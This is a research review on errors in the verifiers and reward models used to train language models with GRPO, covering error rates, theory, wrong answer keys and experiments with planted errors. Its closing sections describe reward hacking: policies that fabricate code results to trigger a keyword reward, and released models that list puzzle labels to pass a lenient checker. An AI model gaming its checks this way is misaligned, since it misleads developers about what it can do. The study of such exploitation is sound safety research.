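This doesn't contradict the 99% precision in the other tests, because the researchers deliberately included equal numbers of answers that only the matcher accepted and answers that only o3 accepted. The sample therefore can't show how common either kind is, but it does show that a matcher's acceptance doesn't prove an answer is correct. A developer who trains on matrices and piecewise functions should measure false positives on those answers rather than rely on a figure from competition problems with numerical answers.

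Unit tests err mainly by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of this. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong. The extended tests had rejected correct programs too, so counting the programs that only stronger tests reject overstates how many wrong programs the weaker tests accept.

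Tests for repairs to real software are even weaker against a deliberate attacker. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repository repairs, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. Incorrect patches from a policy's ordinary attempts would pass less often. Tests written by language models were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the official fix.

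### Model-based verifiers and reward models

Gupta and Joshi compared a rule with a language model used as the verifier on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a Youden index of 0.90. The language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for an index of 0.50. They conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting, but note an exception in AceMath-7B-RM, a scalar reward model for mathematics. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, for an index of 0.59.

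Tao and colleagues tested the same reward model and got a very different result. They used 750 answers, one from each of three language models to each of 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify. Since a scalar reward model outputs a number and not a verdict, they counted a score above a chosen threshold as acceptance. The table converts their figures into error rates. The general-verifier in the table is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers with a key.

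| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl, basic matcher | 0.3% | 89.9% | 0.10 |
| verl, improved matcher | 0.0% | 31.6% | 0.68 |
| Math-Verify | 1.6% | 61.4% | 0.37 |
| general-verifier | 6.3% | 50.5% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 46.4% | 8.3% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 33.5% | 15.8% | 0.51 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 0.50 |
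| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 18.1% | 37.6% | 0.44 |

At the highest threshold, the reward model rejects about as many right answers as in the other study, but it accepts nine times as many wrong ones. The researchers in the earlier study made wrong answers by corrupting answers artificially, whereas Tao and colleagues used mistakes that language models had made. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot because they come with reasoning that reads well. The questions differ too, so this can't be the whole explanation, but the 2.0% figure is not a reason for confidence about training on real rollouts.

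The best and worst scorers in the table are both rules from the same library. The reward model scored answers without an answer key, so its index of 0.5 is more impressive than it looks next to the matchers' scores.

Thresholds matter less under GRPO, which uses the scores directly and compares them only among answers to the same prompt. A more relevant measure is how often a right answer outscores a wrong one in the same group. Tao and colleagues calculated this for the rollouts of one training step, treating the rule's verdicts as correct. The average was 0.79 and the median 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. In 13.7% of the groups the figure was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the reward model's ranking was close to random in those groups. A rule could check all of these answers, so the result is weak evidence about answers that a rule can't check.

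General language models and verifiers trained for the task tend to make different errors. In tests by Li and colleagues, xVerify-8B-I, a trained verifier with 8 billion parameters, judged 90.0% of answers correctly but accepted only 85.5% of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, judged 83.5% correctly and accepted 93.7% of the correct ones. Given the share of correct answers in the set, this implies that the trained verifier accepted about 6% of wrong answers and the general model about 25%. The correct answers that the trained verifier wrongly rejected were concentrated in mathematics, where it accepted 55.8% of correct answers, against 96.5% in chemistry.

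Both models had to give their verdict within eight tokens. When Li and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens, the general model's accuracy hardly changed, at 82.4%, but it rejected about 24% of right answers, up from 6%, and accepted about 12% of wrong ones, down from 25%. So whether a verifier leans towards accepting answers depends partly on its settings. With the eight-token limit, several reasoning models never reached a verdict.

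The scores also depend heavily on how researchers select the answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, started with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. They discarded every answer on which three Qwen models of different sizes agreed, adding Math-Verify to the vote for mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining answers under several prompts. Human annotators reviewed those on which its verdicts still conflicted, most of which went into the test set. These hard cases separate good verifiers from mediocre ones but greatly overstate how often either would err on ordinary answers. The test set also excludes any answer that the first judges all got wrong in the same way. That may be a serious gap, since one analysis that Gupta and Joshi cite found that nine leading judges make such similar errors that they are worth only about two independent votes.

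The annotators recorded the reason for each verdict, and Liu and colleagues sorted the recurring mistakes into more than 30 patterns. Two of them show that equivalence to the key isn't always the right test. If the question asks for an expression in simplest form, a verifier should reject an equivalent but unsimplified one. If the key lists several acceptable answers, one is enough, but a verifier may demand them all. This is the reverse of o3's mistake with the triples, where the question did require all of them. A verifier has to read the question to know whether it requires one answer or the whole list.

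On the test by Aggarwal and colleagues, model-based verifiers agreed with the annotators on between 81.6% and 95.2% of the 168 answers, with larger models usually ahead. The general-verifier that rejected half of the right answers in the table above reached 82.7%. The two best models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, had also written the answers, though a model has less room to favour its own work when checking equivalence with a key than when judging quality. The test contains only answers on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed, so it leaves out every answer on which both were wrong.

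### Wrong answer keys

All these scorers except the scalar reward model depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong, even a perfect verifier rejects the right answer every time and rewards any policy that makes the same mistake as the key.

Gupta and Joshi report wrong references for 11% of HumanEval's problems and wrong labels for about 20% of PRM800K, a dataset of marked reasoning steps. Another team found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions that ask for a database query. When the same team collected answers that a checker had rejected, to use as wrong labels, it found that 16.4% of those answers were right. The checker had rejected some because the official answer was incomplete and others because the equivalence check failed.

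Liu and colleagues added a third label, "invalid", alongside "correct" and "incorrect". It covers ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and responses that broke off, repeated themselves or refused to answer, and it applies to about 7% of their test set. A matcher can only reward or reject a response, and it cannot tell a wrong key from a right one.

Wrong answer keys are a greater risk in synthetic data because no person wrote the key. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B generate 382,920 graduate-level problems and screen out the faulty ones. The model then answered each remaining problem eight times, and the researchers took the majority answer as the key. To count the votes, they had the same model compare the answers in pairs and decide which were equivalent. Its verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. For example, it could judge answer A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but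 A different from C. The researchers therefore checked each verdict against the others and kept a key only if at least five of the eight answers matched. Together with the earlier screening, this left 248,748 problems. The vote removes keys where the model's answers vary too much, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently, which are the ones a policy trained on similar data is most likely to share.

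### Answers that change during training

A test on fixed answers misses any change in a scorer's error rates as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the false-positive rate of a verifier without an answer key, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. This is presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers with an answer key get worse in the same way.

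A test's average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Under GRPO, a problem that the policy always solves contributes nothing to the update, so easy problems lower the average error rate but have little influence on training. The error rate on problems that the policy solves only some of the time would be a better guide to the effect on training, but few studies report it.

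A scorer's error rate can also fall as the policy's outputs change during training. For example, a matcher that rejects unboxed answers trains the policy to use boxes, and then rejects fewer right answers. In that case, a test run before training would overstate the harm. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which takes few resources when a rule does the scoring and a stronger model checks a sample.

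A good score on fixed answers does not guarantee a useful reward. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a policy on their synthetic problems using the general-verifier as the reward. The verifier had agreed with annotators 82.7% of the time, but the policy scored lower after training than before.

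## What wrong rewards do to training, in theory and with planted errors

A scorer's mistakes reach the policy only through the advantages, so their effect depends on how they change GRPO's comparison of the answers in a group. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else, such as the question or the format of the answer. Random errors are the simpler case, and a short calculation can show their effect. Researchers have tested both kinds by planting errors in a correct scorer.

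### How random errors weaken the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward that an answer deserves, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the reward that the scorer gives. Write $\rho_+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho_-$ for the false-negative rate. A wrong answer earns 1 with probability $\rho_+$, so its average reward is $\rho_+$. A right answer earns 1 unless the scorer wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is $1 - \rho_-$. One expression covers both cases:

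$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + (1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)\,r^* = \rho_+ + J\,r^*$$

The average reward is therefore a constant plus the Youden index times the true reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean. If a share $\bar{r}^*$ of the group's answers are right, that mean is on average $\rho_+ + J\bar{r}^*$, and the difference is

$$J\,(r^* - \bar{r}^*)$$

The constant has dropped out, and what remains is the correct comparison multiplied by $J$.

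The table applies this to a rule with $J = 0.90$ and a language model with $J = 0.50$, for a group of eight answers, two of them right. The error rates of the rule and the model on MATH-500 come from Cai and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), as Gupta and Joshi report them.

| | Perfect scorer | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
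| False-positive rate | 0 | 0 | 33.6% |
| False-negative rate | 0 | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Average reward of a right answer | 1 | 0.896 | 0.838 |
| Average reward of a wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.336 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.224 | 0.462 |
| Right answer minus mean | +0.75 | +0.67 | +0.38 |
| Wrong answer minus mean | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.13 |

The language model awards wrong answers a third of a point on average, but right answers also receive that third, so the subtraction removes it. The remaining difference between right and wrong answers is half as large as it should be.

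GRPO also divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large group the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's rewards. On a hard problem nearly all the rewards should be 0, but false positives add many 1s, which raises $\sigma$ and shrinks this gap. With groups of eight, the language model's rewards push the policy towards right answers about 46% as strongly as correct rewards would on a problem it solves a quarter of the time, and about 39% as strongly on a problem it solves one time in twenty. The rule's rewards keep about 90% of the strength in both cases. $J$ alone therefore understates the harm that false positives do on hard problems.

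### Direction and speed of learning

Rad and colleagues follow the effect over a whole training run. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly. In their simplest model, which has one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average. If $J$ is below zero, the policy unlearns what it knew until it is always wrong.

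On this account, a scorer with $J = 0.5$ leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one but takes roughly twice as many steps. The last few errors disappear more slowly, because once the policy is nearly always right, false negatives become the main source of variation in the rewards, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$. If the policy never solves a problem, $1-p$ is zero and so is the rate of change, even with a perfect scorer, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

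In this theory, clipping makes no first-order difference if each update is small enough to keep the probability ratios inside the permitted range. Outside that range, the errors no longer cancel exactly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) calculate in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that even a scorer that reverses half of all groups at random, and so carries no information, leaves a small force that pulls a token's probability back towards the clipping range. They add that Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so halving the signal does not necessarily halve the step.

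A Kullback–Leibler penalty changes the prediction much more, because it pulls the policy back towards its reference copy throughout training. The policy settles where this pull balances the push from the reward, so a weaker push leaves it less accurate. Suppose that the reference copy is right half of the time and the reward term has four times the weight of the penalty. Rad and colleagues' equation then gives a final accuracy of about 82% with a perfect scorer and about 70% with one that misjudges a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones. Longer training doesn't close that gap. The penalty also limits the damage from a misleading scorer. With a $J$ of −0.5, this policy's accuracy would fall to about 30%, not to zero.

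### Training with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Python problems. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation, and treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct. During training they reversed verdicts at random, at rates they chose, and left out the Kullback–Leibler penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

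| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved at first attempt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The order of the results fits the prediction. The claim that noisy runs end at the same accuracy remains untested, because every run stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy ones were still behind. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is far quicker than the theory implies, since so small a negative value should undo learning slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect that as the policy got worse, it wrote answers that ran past the length limit. Their software gave such answers a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

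In the two runs at $J = 0.3$, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues link this to the late-stage rates, but those rates favour the scorer without false negatives, which did worse here. The standard deviation explains the result better. On a problem the policy solves one time in eight, with groups of eight, the scorer with only false negatives gives a push about 25% stronger than the scorer with only false positives.

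Plesner and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of errors matters. They trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with sixteen answers per problem and three tests for each answer. The reward was the share of tests passed. In every arrangement, each test result had a 10% chance of being reversed, so $J$ was always 0.8, but the reversals were grouped into blocks of different shapes. The table gives the average reward on 90 validation problems at the end of training, calculated from the true test results.

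| What the scorer reverses together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct scorer) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all sixteen answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All three tests of one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single test result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that the whole group shared did little harm, but errors in individual answers lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

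The arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason to expect the difference. Reversing a whole group turns each reward $r$ into $1 - r$, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged and flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times the correct one. At 20%, each reversed group cancels a correct one on average, which leaves the average advantage at 60% of its correct size. Reversing single answers instead scrambles the ranking within a group, and it also affects groups that should have no effect on training. If sixteen answers all fail, reversing the whole group makes them all pass, and the advantages remain zero. If the scorer reverses each answer separately with probability 10%, the chance that at least one wrong answer earns a reward is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, and GRPO then reinforces that answer.

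The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with whole-group reversals at more rates, doing three to six runs at each rate. The table compares the average reward at two late checkpoints with the 0.890 reached when training with a correct scorer.

| Groups reversed | $J$ | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
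| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At error rates up to 20%, the losses are within about a point, but the intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points. These intervals reflect only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so a new set of problems would add uncertainty. At 40%, the policy solved fewer problems on the first attempt (75.6%, against 81.4%) but just as many when given sixteen attempts.

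In the runs at 50%, the reward carried no information about correctness, yet their best scores averaged 0.599, above the untrained policy's 0.487. Plesner and colleagues had left one part of the reward uncorrupted, a penalty of 0.25 for failing to supply a code block, so these policies could still learn to format their answers properly. Several later fell below the untrained policy's score. Some of the improvement in the other runs may also come from better formatting.

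In a smaller check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 0.540 before training. After training, it scored 0.600 with a correct scorer, 0.604 with 5% of groups reversed and 0.603 with 30% reversed. Each trained score comes from a single run with a different training algorithm, so the check is consistent with the larger experiment but adds little evidence.

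Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design can't show whether false negatives or false positives are worse. For each group of answers, they made one random decision about whether to apply false negatives to the whole group and another about whether to apply false positives. If only one type of error occurs, every answer gets the same reward and the group has no effect on training. If both occur, the rewards are reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so Rad and colleagues' pair of runs at $J = 0.3$ is better evidence of which error is worse.

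Some policies tolerate random errors much less well. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment from Lv and colleagues' *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025) that reversed the reward for every answer to some of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% with none. At 50% it learned nothing, as the theory predicts for $J = 0$. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also cover a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which reversing rewards independently lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a Kullback–Leibler penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

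### Errors that depend on the answer

A policy can learn from systematic errors in the reward but not from random ones, because the way an answer is written doesn't affect how likely a random error is. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of systematic error in a scorer for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. With a correct scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

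Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. One scorer rejected right answers that contained a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas, and the policy stopped using the marker and then learned normally. Another rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate began near 100%, which would stop almost all learning if the errors were random and permanent, but fell quickly. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can recover this way only if it can avoid the error by writing differently. If a scorer rejects every answer to questions from some domain, the policy learns nothing from training on that domain.

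Systematic false positives were much more harmful. In one test the scorer accepted any number within a set percentage of the correct answer. A 10% tolerance, for example, would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the answer is 79.637. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. By then almost every answer earned a reward, answers in the same group received identical rewards, and the policy stopped improving at a mediocre level.

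In another test, the scorer accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy reached 85.6% with a correct scorer, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Egashira and colleagues read the outputs and found that with "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did the sum as before. With "python", it began to write code it could not run, then made up the result. In one example, it gave −033.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

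Training collapses because code-style answers earn a reward every time, while answers with ordinary working are right about one time in five at the start. GRPO therefore moves the policy towards code, where its arithmetic is worse, and correct answers in ordinary style become rarer. Under the theory of random errors, training would at worst stall, because this scorer never rejects a right answer and so its $J$ can't fall below zero.

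To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. It is the average advantage, calculated with correct rewards, of the answers that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain $t$, and $A^*$ is the correct advantage. In a group of eight answers with two right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that appears in both right answers and two wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or about +0.58. A phrase that appears in four wrong answers and no right ones has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

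The researchers then trained one policy per trigger, with triggers drawn from 149 candidate phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's answers. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, including the rarer ones, which spread along with the correct answers they accompanied. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the more frequent ones led to collapse, and the rarer ones died out before the policy could exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy also did not exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time.

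A low error rate at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. The clearest demonstration is a variant of the tolerance test in which the scorer accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong numbers it accepted, which lowered the initial false-positive rate, yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. A policy still gains by aiming at the right number when the tolerance covers both sides, whereas a one-sided tolerance rewards it for aiming too high or too low.

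These triggers are artificial and the task is simple arithmetic, which makes the cause clear. Policies have also found unplanted flaws in real verifiers and judges.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key is a systematic error that depends on the question. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and the key contains that wrong answer. The rule then rejects every right answer and accepts a third of the wrong ones (0.2 out of 0.6). For this problem $J$ is 1 − 0.33 − 1 = −0.33, so training makes the policy worse at it, however well the rule matches answers with keys.

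Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. They took the keys from an earlier study and removed the 16.4% that turned out to be right, which left 12,769 problems. When every key was wrong, the trained policy scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC, another American competition. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

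When each model gave a single answer, the policy trained on wrong keys still slightly beat the untrained model. This is probably due to formatting. A rule rewards only answers it can find, so even training on wrong keys teaches the policy to put its answer in a box. A policy that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for using the box did as well or better. When the models could try each problem several times, the policy trained on wrong keys did worse than the untrained model by up to 6.1%, which suggests that it had lost some of its ability to find right answers.

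The training records show how this happens. The policy received 149% more reward with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers it was already likely to give. Its outputs also became less varied and shorter. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. On AIME, the average answer had 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training with correct keys.

Answer keys drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving the policy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model. The policy could match such a key only by luck, so nearly every update came from a false positive. These runs used groups of sixteen answers, in which a single rewarded answer has an advantage of +3.87.

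Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on a corrected test set than those trained on the corrected examples.

The titles of these two papers, one calling an imperfect verifier good enough and the other calling noisy data destructive, conflict less than they appear to. Gupta and Joshi point out that the papers study different errors. Plesner and colleagues redrew which rewards to reverse each time a problem came up, so over several passes most problems received mostly correct rewards. A wrong answer key, by contrast, produces the same error on every pass. When the keys come from the policy's own mistakes, they also reward the same faulty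 habits across many problems, so the errors reinforce one another.

Part of the disagreement is also about wording, since the measured losses are similar at moderate error rates. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5% with a tenth of the keys wrong, which is well inside Plesner and colleagues' interval for reversing a tenth of the groups. With half of the keys wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was a little over 3%, and Lv and colleagues' policy lost 3.8 points there with 40% of questions reversed. A developer may reasonably accept a loss of that size to avoid an expensive scorer. But it is large compared with the gains from many improvements to the training algorithm, and correcting the keys would recover it.

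### Why random rewards helped some models

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, found that random rewards can improve a model's math score, although in theory they should teach it nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

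Rulin Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. They argue that clipping combined with random rewards amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, and that this model tends to reason in a code-like style that suits mathematics. Plesner and colleagues show by calculation that clipping can have some effect even with uninformative rewards, but the force they find only pulls probabilities back towards the clipping range.

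A reply by Wu and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore help the model recall memorized answers, which would explain the weak result on AIME 2025 and the failure of the effect in other model families.

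Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026), dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to how strong the models were before training. The three studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The contamination evidence seems strongest on MATH-500, because it doesn't depend on how anyone ran the reinforcement learning, but it can't explain gains in models that hadn't memorised the test.

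*Spurious Rewards* also reported gains of up to 24% on MATH-500 from training on wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang re-checked those keys and found that training on the truly wrong ones did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. They too call their finding contamination, but they mean that some of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, not that the model had memorised the test.

This dispute also affects how to read the other experiments. A policy can improve on an old benchmark even when its reward carries no information, so a small drop in performance under noisy rewards may partly show that the reward contributed little to the improvement. Zhu and Kang guard against this by including AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after their model's last update.

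### Correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, a developer can try to undo their effect. The standard *backward correction* replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho_+}{J}$$

For the language model with $\rho_+ = 0.336$ and $J = 0.502$, an accepted answer now earns +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. A right answer averages 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, which is 1, and a wrong one averages 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67, which is 0, so the averages match the true rewards.

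The correction makes updates noisier, because each verdict now moves the reward by $1/J$, here about 2. With $J = 0.1$ it would move it by 10, and the updates would become very erratic. The correction also has no effect if the developer applies it before GRPO's normalisation, since shifting and rescaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Gupta and Joshi note that the main corrections, from Cai and colleagues and from El Mansouri and colleagues (*Noise-corrected GRPO*), therefore come after normalisation. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate. That fits the derivation, in which random errors multiply the signal by $J$ and the correction divides by it.

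Cai and colleagues also proposed a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-negative rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rule's rejections to a small verifier. When the planted false negatives depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real scorers, the gains over a rule were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with learned reward models, whose error rates they estimated on a labelled set of answers.

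The forward correction failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. With half of the keys wrong, neither this correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every test, and all of them stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO with correct keys. On the database questions, runs using the correction were 5.1% to 16.3% below runs trained on corrected examples, and for one model the correction made results worse. A likely reason is that these methods assume one error rate for all questions. $J$ is 1 for a problem with a correct key and negative for a problem with a wrong key, so no single factor fixes both, and a stronger update strengthens what the model learns from wrong keys as well as from correct ones.

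Neither team tested its correction against false positives whose rate changes as the policy learns to trigger them. In Egashira and colleagues' tolerance test, the false-positive rate approached 100% within about 50 steps, so an estimate made before training would soon have been useless.

As a different remedy, Egashira and colleagues used the correct scorer on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. When the fault caused a plateau, using the correct scorer on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. When it caused collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and they had to use the correct scorer on every second step to prevent the collapse. In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty scorer then accepted everything, so its steps had no effect and the policy learned only from the correct scorer.

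## When the model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes

GRPO gives a false positive the same advantage as a right answer in the same group, so it reinforces whatever the scorer accepts. A policy can learn to exploit a false positive only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger the error and those answers receive a higher average reward than its ordinary attempts.

Large training runs make the first condition easy to meet. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled 512 answers per step, so a habit that appears in one answer in 10,000 would turn up about every twenty steps. If that answer is the only one in its group to receive a reward, the update strongly reinforces the habit. The second condition depends on how often the policy already succeeds. An answer that always triggers a false positive scores only 0.1 higher than ordinary attempts on a problem where they average 0.9, but 0.9 higher where they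 average 0.1. The incentive to exploit the scorer should therefore be strongest on problems the policy can't yet solve.

Training reward rises whether the policy is getting better at the task or at triggering false positives. To tell the difference, developers need to also score the policy with a stronger reference evaluator. If the training reward keeps rising while the reference score stalls or falls, that is a sign of exploitation.

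### Exploitation of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, labels each one eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A common checker tests only whether the answer gives the listed trains their correct labels, so an answer that lists each train's label passes without stating a general rule.

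The researchers built a stricter checker that also applies the answer to a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about colour still works on the copy, but a list of names doesn't. They then trained two identical models, changing only which checker supplied the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, the lenient checker's reward began to diverge from the stricter checker's score at about step 250, and the gap was 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the flaw caused the behaviour, though it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

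Released models show a similar pattern. Helff and colleagues found such lists in answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, which developers trained with RLVR, and none from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. Together, the models produced 40 cases on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones, which fits the expectation that models gain most from exploitation where honest success is rare. GPT-5-mini went from no cases at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The comparison between families is weaker evidence than the paired training runs, because the released models differ in much more than their rewards.

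Unit tests gave a different result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks using MBPP's own tests. There are about three per task, and they accept some wrong programs. For comparison, he trained the same model on the same tasks but replaced the original tests with about a hundred others per task. He did five runs of 400 steps in each setting, and preregistered the hypothesis, margin and analysis for the main comparison.

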